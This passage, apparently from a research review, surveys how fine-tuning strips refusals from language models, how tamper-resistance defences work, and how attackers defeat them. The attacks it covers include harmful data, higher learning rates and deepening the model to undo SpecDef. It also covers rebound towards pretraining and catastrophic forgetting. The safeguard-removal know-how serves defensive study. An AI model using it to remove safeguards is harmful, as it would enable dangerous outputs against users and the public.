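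Safety training seems to create much of this separation. In base models, Orgad and colleagues usually could not reduce harmful answers without a similar loss of general ability. They also disabled refusals in a series of checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3. The separation mostly disappeared in checkpoints up to and including supervised fine-tuning, but remained in those from preference training onwards. So safety training, or at least preference training, changes more than the opening words of a reply.

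The pruned models also stayed safer after harmless fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, the pruned Llama model scored 0.036 and the ordinary one 0.300, where lower is safer. The benefit was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without. But fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to write harmful answers, although some of these answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Pruning therefore gives some protection against accidental loss of safety, but much less against an attacker with a few dozen harmful examples.

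### Would more safety training help?

Hsiung and colleagues tested this directly by building their own assistants from the Llama 2 base model. They trained each one on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 safety examples. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter model before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. The safety sets of 1,000 and 5,000 examples are random samples, and SAMSum is a dataset of chat conversations with summaries.

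| Safety examples | Before | After 100 harmful pairs | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 7,774 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

More safety data helped noticeably against harmless fine-tuning but did little against harmful fine-tuning, where 100 pairs almost cancelled the effect of 7,774 safety examples. The one-logit model predicts this kind of weak protection, although the experiment covers too few dataset sizes to test for a logarithmic relationship. In a version with 1,000 safety examples, most of the damage occurred within the first five training steps, as unsafe answers rose from 22% to 70%.

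*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models that researchers attacked with harmless data alone. Models that refused more before the attack also refused more after it, but they still lost a large share of their refusals.

Hsiung and colleagues mainly asked whether the choice of safety data matters. They ranked safety examples by how closely the model's activations on them resembled its activations on the later fine-tuning data, then trained one assistant on the most similar examples and another on the least similar. The two were about equally safe at first, but the one trained on similar examples usually lost more of its safety after fine-tuning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with 5,000 safety examples, 80.3% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on SAMSum when the safety data was similar, compared with 70.0% when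 it was dissimilar.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data similar to the safety data passes through the same internal pathways, so the new training overwrites the weights that produce refusals. This fits Ren's analysis of learning dynamics, in which training on one input has more effect on inputs the network processes similarly. It also gives developers a reason to keep their safety data private, since an attacker who has seen it could choose similar fine-tuning data.

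The effect is modest, though. After training on 100 harmful pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 similar safety examples gave unsafe answers 67.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the one with dissimilar examples. Guo and colleagues also found that harmless examples did about as much damage whether or not their gradients conflicted with safety. Avoiding the worst data may make safeguards fail less badly, but it does not prevent the failure.

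### Hardening a model before release

If ordinary safety training is easy to undo, a developer can try to train the model to resist later training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen methods for doing this. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either one. In the paper's terms, anchoring methods aim to make harmful training fail, while self-destruction methods let it succeed but cause it to ruin the model's general abilities.

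The methods use four forms of loss, all built on an ordinary alignment loss, L_align. For a model with weights θ, L_align is the sum of a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and a capability loss, L_c, which is low when the model does well on ordinary tasks.

The first form trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs it slightly:

max over small δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

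Training searches for the disturbance δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations, while VAA disturbs its weights. VAA also emphasizes the safety examples the model does worst on.

A developer can also try to remove the information that an attacker would build on:

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ)

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, so subtracting it trains the model to predict them badly. R penalises useful structure in the activations for harmful text. RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, pushes those activations towards random noise.

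The third form simulates an attack during the defender's own training:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack

Here R penalises anything the defender does not want in the attacked model. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the resulting drop in loss on harmful data. TAR simulates several steps and trains the model to resist throughout. CTRAP uses the same form to make the model self-destruct, by training the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

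The last form ties harmful learning to the loss of other abilities:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SEAM, for example, trains the model so that the gradient of the harmful loss, g_h, points away from the gradient of the capability loss, g_c. A small attack step with learning rate η changes the capability loss by about −η (g_h · g_c). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the capability loss rises, so every step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SDD instead trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

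Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of the four forms protects the model against a limited attack, such as a small disturbance or a short simulated run, but an attacker can exceed that limit once the model is released.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The defences were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method they adapted for this purpose. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

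Harmfulness was higher after further training than at release in all 72 defended runs. The rises averaged 0.372 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some were very small. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended model (0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528). In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses often delayed the rise only briefly.

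Some attacks also made the model more capable. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But even before the attack, the defence had lowered the model's capability score to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. The score then fell to 0.378 during the attack at the highest learning rate. Few developers would want to release such a weakened model, and a longer attack might have broken the defence anyway.

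In other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also less capable. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, while capability fell by about an eighth, from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss many attackers could accept. VAA on Qwen3 hindered the attack more. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, and capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

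These results come from one harmful dataset and one random seed per run. Zloczower and colleagues also did not test RepNoise or TAR. Qi and colleagues had already found that small changes to the attack, such as a different seed or learning-rate schedule, could overturn the original claims about both defenses.

*TamperBench*, which covers TAR, tries 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. All 21 open models in the main comparison, including five defended versions of Llama 3, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. A defence that holds against one fixed attack may therefore fail against someone who can try a few dozen settings.

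### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Even if these defences only delay an attack, a long enough delay could make it too expensive. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the training steps that versions of Llama 3.1 8B needed to regain enough hazardous knowledge to score above 60% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology.

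| Defence | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 |
| RepNoise | not reached after 510 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached after 510 | 66 |

Both defences look strong at the lowest rate, but an attacker who raises the rate can break either one in fewer steps than it took to break the undefended model at the lowest rate. A model pretrained on filtered data took longer to break than a model with either defence.

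Rosati and colleagues then asked how far any method of this kind could go. The speed of gradient descent depends on the curvature of the loss. If the largest curvature is L, the learning rate has to be around 1/L or training becomes unstable. For a well-behaved loss and the best method of its type, the guaranteed number of steps is about

√(2L d² / ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Fine-tuning usually starts close to a solution, so a defender cannot do much about d, but can increase L.

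Their own method, SpecDef, does this by enlarging a few components of some weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The released model behaves almost exactly as before, but its loss is much more sharply curved. At strong enough settings, training broke down at every learning rate they tried. At weaker settings, larger gradients sometimes made the attack faster.

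They also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of protection. Let M be the largest factor by which any weight matrix in the model can stretch its input. An attacker can reduce M to its k-th root by making the model up to k times as deep. If the defender has raised M to 10,000, making the model four times as deep brings it down to 10. If the defender has raised M to 100 million, getting it down to 10 takes a model eight times as deep. Multiplying M by 10,000 therefore only doubles the depth the attacker needs. As in the one-logit model, the attacker's work grows with the logarithm of the defense's strength.

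Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, the result applies to any defence that works by slowing training in this way, but it does not rule out defences that work differently. Rosati and colleagues also distinguish a determined attacker from someone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident. Slowing training can still be useful in the second case, because that person is not trying to get around the defence.

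### When a provider runs the training

A delay is much more useful if the provider never releases the model's weights. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can set a learning rate that customers can't raise, and it can limit the number of steps. At the lowest rate in the table above, the protection from both TAR and RepNoise lasted at least 510 steps. But a low learning rate and a short run also limit what honest customers can teach the model.

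The provider can also mix its own safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe answers when they added examples amounting to 3% of Alpaca or 10% of the harmful pairs. For the model with all 7,774 original safety examples, the share of unsafe answers fell from 32.3% to 21.7% after Alpaca and from 64.0% to 44.3% after the harmful pairs. A second method uses a backdoor for defence. The provider puts a secret phrase in its safety examples, so that the model learns to associate the phrase with safe answers, and then adds the phrase to later requests. This reduced unsafe answers to 3.7% after Alpaca and 27.3% after the harmful pairs. On Alpaca, the model's score for general helpfulness also fell, from 5.96 to 5.26 out of 10.

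Guo and colleagues tested two options that need no extra data: using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and using ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. Both reduced the early collapse of refusals, but they helped less as the fine-tuning dataset grew.

If safeguards fail anyway, a provider can try to repair them before the customer uses the model. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, which makes sense if fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them. But in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put four models through rounds of harmful training and repair, and found that the most effective repair method made the models less useful. They also found that some models resisted harmful training more than others, and that repeated rounds left lasting effects.

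Harmless data can weaken refusals too, so a provider can't rely only on screening the data for harmful content. It also has to test each fine-tuned model on harmful requests before handing it over.

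## Does further fine-tuning return a model to its pretrained behaviour?

One possible reason models lose their refusals so easily is elasticity, the pull back towards pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea and won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The paper defines "resistance" as a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original predictions, and "rebound" as a post-trained model's tendency to return quickly to those predictions when new training opposes the post-training. "Inverse alignment" means bringing the model back to roughly where it started with a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset, the examples that taught it to behave well.

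### Prediction as compression

The theory relies on a link between predicting text and compressing it. Arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. A token that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. This number of bits is the training loss on the token in different units, so a model that predicts a text better compresses it more. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length.

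Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a tree of possible answers that branches at every token, with a weight on each branch for how often it occurs. They assume that a model can learn the tree down to some depth, and that larger models can go deeper. A model trained on several datasets learns the average of their trees, weighted by size:

q = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

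D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new fine-tuning data. |D₁| is the size of D₁, p₁ is the probability of an answer in D₁, and so on. The theorem concerns what happens to the compression of D₁ and D₂ as D₃ grows. Up to a constant,

change in compression rate on D₂ / change in compression rate on D₁ ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

Suppose the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set. If the new data changes the compression rate on pretraining text by 0.00001, it changes the rate on alignment data by about 0.01. Further fine-tuning therefore removes behaviour learned from a small dataset long before it removes behaviour learned from a large one.

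Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so if the pretraining spring is 1,000 times as stiff, it stretches a thousandth as far.

### Where the theorem falls short

Suppose that in the pretraining data, 90% of responses to a certain dangerous request comply and 10% refuse, while in the alignment data all of them refuse. With the same 1,000-to-1 ratio, a model trained on both together would average them and refuse (1,000 × 0.1 + 1)/1,001, or 10.1%, of the time. Real safety training can bring refusals close to 100%, because developers train on the alignment data last and mostly without the pretraining data.

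Adding new data a tenth the size of the alignment set lowers the refusal rate from 10.090% to 10.089% if all the new examples show compliance, but raises it to 10.094% if only half do. In both cases, the loss on the alignment data changes about 1,000 times as much as the loss on the pretraining data, which agrees with the theorem, but the two losses move in opposite directions.

There is a general reason for this. When a model has reached the lowest possible total loss on D₁ and D₂ combined, no small change can lower the total further, so to a first approximation

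|D₁| × (change in loss on D₁) + |D₂| × (change in loss on D₂) = 0

The size ratio follows from this equation without any special assumption about the data. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities of different answers follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and they name this as the main limitation of their theory. The direction of the changes is a more serious problem. In the equation, one dataset gains what the other loses, but in the theorem, a "normalised" compression rate rises for both. The paper treats a rise in this rate as worse compression, although by its formula a higher rate is better. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how strongly new data affects each dataset, but not the claim that new data generally makes alignment worse, since that depends on what the new data contains.

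Training in sequence causes another difficulty. If a developer trains on the alignment data until the loss on it stops falling, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so a very small change to the weights hardly affects it. The loss on pretraining text could then be more sensitive than the alignment loss. Refusals do break easily in practice, but the theorem does not explain why. Refusals are concentrated in a few opening tokens and a few internal directions, which is at least as good an explanation.

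### Training backwards and forwards

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used three datasets: Alpaca; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of labelled safe and unsafe replies. They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each part.

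They then had the checkpoints answer new prompts, and trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. If a model tends to keep its pretrained predictions, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers should be easier and give a lower loss than the reverse. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, though by very different amounts.

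| Model and dataset | Checkpoints | Loss training backwards | Loss training forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 3 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 1 and 3 | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

A gap of 0.0002 means little by itself, but 27 results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. They may still have a cause other than a pull towards pretraining. The later checkpoint has trained on everything the earlier one did, so the earlier one's answers should be fairly easy for it to predict, while the earlier checkpoint has not trained on some of the data behind the later one's answers. The two runs also train on different texts, and one set of answers may have a lower loss because it is more predictable.

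### Faster falls after more training

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe replies from BeaverTails in the other. Models with more positive training had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster when the negative training began. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state and resisting further change.

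The early fall was also faster in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens). On film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative stage used preference training, and when the negative examples came before the positive ones. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the effect as well.

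Elasticity predicts these trends, but there may be a simpler explanation. Larger models and those with more pretraining often learn from fewer examples, whether or not the examples are harmful. To separate the two explanations, one could train each base model directly on the negative examples and see whether the larger ones still changed faster. Starting scores may also matter, because a model with a higher score can drop further.

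After negative training, the models with the most positive training scored worse than the others, which doesn't fit the spring analogy well. If they had all been returning to the same pretrained state, their scores should have met at that state's score without crossing.

In a partial replication, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on one kind of behaviour and then on its opposite (*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*). The models quickly returned to their starting scores, but they did so regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned broadly bad behaviour from harmful advice also recovered within a few steps of training on good advice, so quick reversal is not specific to safety training.

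Huang and colleagues explain the reversal without referring to the size of the pretraining set. They divide the effect of a training step into the push from the new data and a "rebound force" that comes from the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the others, and leaving out a common scaling factor, the rebound force is

−s × C_safe + (1 − s) × C_unsafe

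Here s is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. C_safe measures how concentrated its safe answers are by summing the squares of their probabilities. It is 1 if every safe answer is the same, and 0.1 if the model spreads them evenly over ten possibilities. C_unsafe does the same for unsafe answers.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are safe and C_unsafe is 0.1. If the model always refuses in the same words, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89, a strong push towards unsafe answers. If it uses ten refusal wordings equally often, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. If only 10% of its answers are safe and it still uses the ten wordings equally, the force is +0.08, a push towards safe answers. In this calculation, pretraining affects the force only through the model's current predictions.

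Huang and colleagues tested the effect of concentration with four safety datasets built on the same harmful prompts. The narrowest paired every prompt with one fixed refusal, and the most varied used safe replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared them at equal levels of safety. This happened with both harmful fine-tuning and Alpaca. The number of prompts was the same throughout, so dataset size alone cannot explain the difference. The result supports the formula only indirectly, because they could not measure the forces in models this large.

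### Does the model really go back?

A model's predictions can remain changed after its safety score returns to the baseline. Huang and colleagues took Gemma models whose scores had returned to the baseline and measured how well they still predicted the text from the first stage of training. In one run on BeaverTails, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 for a model trained on safe answers for 128 steps before the reversal, and −1.041 for one trained for 1,024 steps. A typical token's probability therefore rose from about 25% in the base model to 35% after the longest training.

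By this measure, which is closely related to the compression rate in Ji and colleagues' theory, the models had not returned to their pretrained behaviour. Their earlier training also made them relearn the first behaviour faster, and the effect was stronger when that training had lasted longer. Similarly, models that had apparently recovered from training on harmful advice became misaligned again after only a few more steps of that training.

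Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the distance from the pretrained model more directly. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, selecting examples with large gradients, examples with medium gradients, or examples at random. They compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained and aligned versions using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ.

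| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with large gradients left both models closest to their pretrained versions. They also did the most damage to safety, raising Qwen's attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with medium gradients. But Llama was still much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

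The content of the examples may explain the movement. Many examples with large gradients called for short answers, as in classification, whereas the aligned models tended to write at length. Training on short answers could undo part of an assistant's style without any general tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones, but only for the 1,000 weights in each part of the network that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the middle layers there was no meaningful difference.

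The clearest evidence against a return to pretrained behaviour comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, put them through ordinary post-training, and then fine-tuned them on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. At intervals they gave the models written scenarios and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The models chose the misaligned action about as often as they had at the end of post-training, rather than returning to their pretrained rates. An early draft had reported a return after a shorter run, but the longer run did not reproduce it.

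The dataset sizes make this a reasonable test of the theory. The models were trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training, nearly 140 times the roughly 4 billion used in supervised fine-tuning, and the new data was less than a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set. If size alone determined which behaviour was lost, the effects of post-training should have been vulnerable. However, Tice and colleagues tested one size of model with one mixture of new data, and choosing between two written options may be more resistant to further training than refusing a dangerous request.

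These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can quickly reverse recently learned behaviour, but weaker evidence that pretraining causes the reversal. In most of the rebound experiments, the new data trained the model to do the opposite of what it had learned from the old data, so ordinary learning would also have moved it back. When the new data was unrelated to the behaviour, as with Alpaca, Dolly or Python, the results were mixed.

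### What a pull towards pretraining would protect

If elasticity is real, a strong base model resists change, but the resistance protects behaviour learned in pretraining. Knowledge, fluency and a readiness to answer any request would be hard to remove. Refusals and other values that developers add later would be the easiest to remove, and more pretraining would make them even easier to remove. Ji and colleagues warn that effective inverse alignment would make it much easier to strip safeguards from open models.

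The same tendency to return to pretrained behaviour could work against an attacker who wants to instil something foreign to the base model, such as a bizarre belief or a broadly malicious character. Clean training might remove the new behaviour quickly, as it seemed to do in Huang and colleagues' misaligned models. But the misalignment also came back quickly in those models, so a developer could not safely treat a normal test score as proof of recovery.

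Developers could also try to make the pull toward pretrained behaviour useful by training good values into the base model, but there is some evidence that later training can outweigh such efforts. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers gave a model similar in size to o4-mini extra midtraining on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. In tests unlike those documents, further reinforcement learning affected the model's alignment more than the midtraining did.

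Post-training is also growing relative to earlier training. For the K2-Horizon flagship, earlier training was only about 50 times as large as supervised fine-tuning, before counting reinforcement learning. If relative size matters in the way Ji and colleagues propose, behaviour taught throughout such a large post-training stage should be harder to undo than the 1,000-to-1 example suggests. Refusals would be less protected if only a small part of that data still taught them.

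## What does a model forget when it is trained on something new?

A model can lose old behaviour even when it is trained on unrelated data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In most of the rebound experiments, the new data was related to the old behaviour. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after training a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first.

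### How new training overwrites old

A network uses the same weights for different tasks, so training it only on new data can overwrite what it learned before. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). New training then teaches it to answer 0 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that answer, so gradient descent lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now answers 1 for the old input instead of 2. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 0 and 2, which give the correct answer for each.

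A network can therefore forget even when it has room for both tasks. The most direct remedy is replay, mixing some of the old data back in. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed that text generated by a language model can serve as this data, because it resembles the text the model trained on. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 assistant to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated earlier. This prevented almost all of the decline in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports much less forgetting with replay, or when the new data first appears early in training.

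Marek and colleagues replayed text that looked like pretraining data, such as research abstracts and code. It presumably contained few refusals, and they did not test whether the new training reduced refusals.

### Do larger models forget less?

Two early studies gave opposite answers. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, mainly studied image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million images. They fine-tuned each classifier to recognise five kinds of animal and vehicle, then five others. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

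Larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones, but networks trained from scratch forgot about as much whatever their size. Pretrained networks still forgot less than those trained from scratch when Ramasesh and colleagues cut short the pretrained networks' training on the first task so that both kinds started from the same accuracy. A preliminary test on language models gave similar results.

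In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found more forgetting in larger models. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in turn, including simplifying text and composing headlines, and tested the models' general abilities along the way. Averaged over the five stages, the smallest model lost 9.5% of its initial knowledge score and the largest lost 18.4%. The table gives the scores before the first task and after the last.

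| Parameters | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 56.2 | 47.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 59.2 | 49.2 |

The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25. The largest model started eight points above that and the smallest two points above, and both ended close to 25. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. The largest model's reasoning score also fell the most, but it still ended seven points above the smallest model's.

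Another difference is that Ramasesh and colleagues tested a skill their model had just learned in fine-tuning, whereas Luo and colleagues tested abilities their model had before it was trained on any of the five tasks.

Newer results still conflict on whether larger models forget less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), larger models consistently forgot less about languages missing from the fine-tuning data, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did much better than the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Forgetting grew with the amount of fine-tuning data. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports more forgetting in larger models across a wide range of sizes. It suggests that larger models forget less mainly when the new dataset is also large, as in continued pretraining.

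How much a model forgets may depend more on how full it is than on how large it is. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. At a fixed size, models forgot more if they had been pretrained for longer. When the researchers strongly penalised forgetting, the small and heavily trained models could not learn Spanish to the target level. As in the two-weight example, no setting of their weights suited both tasks.

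Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how close a current large model is to its limit. It does suggest why a larger model could forget either more or less than a smaller one trained on the same text. The larger model has more spare capacity, but it may also have learned more that it can lose.

### When more pretraining makes a model more fragile

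Ramasesh and colleagues found no case where longer pretraining increased forgetting, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found one in OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters. The paper compares a version saved after 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining with one saved after 3 trillion. The later version was better before fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, with the learning rate chosen separately for each version, it scored about 3% lower than the earlier one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its performance was then about the same as that of a version with half as much pretraining.

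This is the most direct evidence that more pretraining can make a model more fragile, though the losses were small. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

To look for a cause, the researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but sometimes made the model learn the new task less well.

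The paper explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If the network has width d and the noise has size γ, learning another feature of strength σ changes the expected loss after noise by at least

2dγ²σ − σ²

The σ² term is the improvement from learning a feature of strength σ, and 2dγ²σ is the extra damage that noise can do through it. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the damage is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 2 can then lower the loss by as much as 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain to be learned, so each one adds more potential damage than improvement.

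Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for small updates to a network near the end of pretraining:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Curvature here means how sharply the pretraining loss bends upwards in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. If longer pretraining doubles the curvature, the same update raises the pretraining loss by twice as much.

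Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the rising curvature to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, and its estimated curvature stayed steady during that time. When the rate began to fall, the curvature rose steeply, and so did the forgetting caused by fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence does not prove cause and effect. The learning rate may also not be the whole explanation. The small models in the overtraining paper all had their rate lowered to zero, yet those with more pretraining were more fragile.

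Developers can reduce this fragility with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to keep its loss low even after a small harmful shift in its weights. Watts and colleagues found that SAM cut forgetting by 80% in a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code, compared with an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well. They also used SAM to train OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens after its initial 4 trillion. This model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics than one with ordinary midtraining.

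Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay helped too, even when they made the base model slightly worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes the decay entirely, in tests that include 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when fine-tuning shifts gradually from pretraining text to instructions.

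These experiments measured the loss of abilities, and it is unclear whether refusals become more fragile in the same way. Fragile abilities may even hinder an attacker who needs the model to stay capable. If so, a base model with flatter curvature could be easier to make harmful without damaging its abilities, but none of these papers tested harmful fine-tuning.

### Has the ability gone, or does the model no longer use it?

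A model that scores low after fine-tuning may still have the underlying knowledge. According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Kotha and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuning mostly skews how a model infers which task a prompt calls for.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested forgetting with invented facts, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They pretrained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictional people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

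They then retrained saved copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. This retraining could not restore lost facts, because the test questions were about different people. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% for the copy saved at the end. So the model had kept almost all of the facts but had stopped producing them in response to questions.

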